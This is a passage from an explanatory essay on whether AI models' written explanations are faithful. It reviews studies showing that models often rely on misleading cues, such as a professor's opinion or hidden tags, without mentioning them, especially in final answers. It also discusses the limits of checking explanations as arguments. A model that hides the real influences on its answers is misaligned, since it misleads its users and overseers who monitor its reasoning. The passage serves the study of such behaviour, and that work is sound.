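With the professor's opinion, this reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. More responses hardly raised it for the tags or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the large increase as a sign that the model's single explanations were incomplete. However, if each response has a 13.4% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 will do so is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 90%. A user who reads one response would see no mention of the cue about six times out of seven.

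An explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, and a low score on the cue test doesn't show that the written reasoning is irrelevant. But for a user who wants to know whether the model relied on a shortcut, leaving out the professor's opinion is a serious flaw, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

Where the cue appears in a model's output also matters. Reasoning models write a long thinking text before a shorter final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined both in 10,506 cases where a misleading cue had influenced the answer.

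| | Final answer mentions the cue | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the cue in about 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only about 33%. These figures come from a keyword search, which can't distinguish giving the cue as a reason from mentioning it in passing. They are also much higher than those of Zaman and Srivastava, who used small models with no separate thinking text and counted mentions more strictly.

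How open models are about a cue also depends on the kind of cue, but the studies disagree about which kinds they are more open about. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models from every family it tested were less open about cues that applied social pressure than about those that involved breaking a rule. Zaman and Srivastava found that their models mentioned a professor's opinion more often than a tag in the formatting.

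*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models available in December 2025, using cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. In ordinary conditions, the models' responses mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials. Among the models with hundreds of trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall figure includes trials in which the cue did not change the answer, and a model that ignored a cue has little reason to mention it. The figure therefore doesn't show that four fifths of the explanations were unfaithful.

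When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of responses. He concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the follow-up question directs attention to the hints, so a model could find one then without having used it before.

Instructing the models in advance to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%. In a separate test without hints, however, 68.2% of responses were still counted as reporting one, and the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Some of those false reports may come from the counting method, which searched for words like "hint" and "notice" that would also occur in "I notice no hints".

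In general, people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning can miss influences on its answers.

### Checking an explanation as an argument

One reply is that a user can check an explanation as an argument even if it is unfaithful. Mathematicians accept a proof if every step is valid, however its author found it. Similarly, if a model labels "A dog is sleeping in his bed" a contradiction of a premise about a dog swimming, a reader can confirm that a dog can't do both at once, whether or not the model relied on the word "sleeping". This view fits Camburu's remark that correct arguments can reassure users, and her practice of grading explanations by whether they are correct.

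A reader who checks every argument can catch many mistakes. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives a good argument each time, but gives bad arguments for its 100 wrong answers. If the reader accepts all the good arguments and rejects 80% of the bad ones, they accept 920 answers, and 97.8% of those are right. If the questions come from a new source where the model's shortcut fails and only 500 answers are right, the reader accepts 600, and 83.3% of those are right. Rejections rise from 80 to 400, which warns the reader that the model is making more mistakes.

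This depends on how well the reader can recognize bad arguments. If the explanations are more persuasive and the reader rejects only 30% of the bad ones, 970 of the 1,000 answers remain and only 92.8% are right. Some bad arguments also rest on true statements. A model could justify sending home a pneumonia patient with asthma by citing the low death rate for such patients in the hospital records, and only a reader who knew that those patients had received intensive care would see what was wrong.

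Arguments outside mathematics are rarely conclusive. A good argument may omit facts that count against its conclusion, and a reader who checks only the stated reasons won't notice. Checking the stated reasons therefore gives the most assurance when the reader can verify every step and no omitted fact could change the conclusion.

Even a conclusive argument for one answer does not show that the model will answer the next question well or treat similar cases alike. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to one applicant and approves one for another. The stated reason is low savings for the refusal and a steady job for the approval, but both applicants have low savings and steady jobs, and the model actually relied on their postcodes. Each stated reason may be true and acceptable on its own, so checking the two arguments separately would not reveal the reliance on postcodes, but changing a postcode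 and running the model again could.
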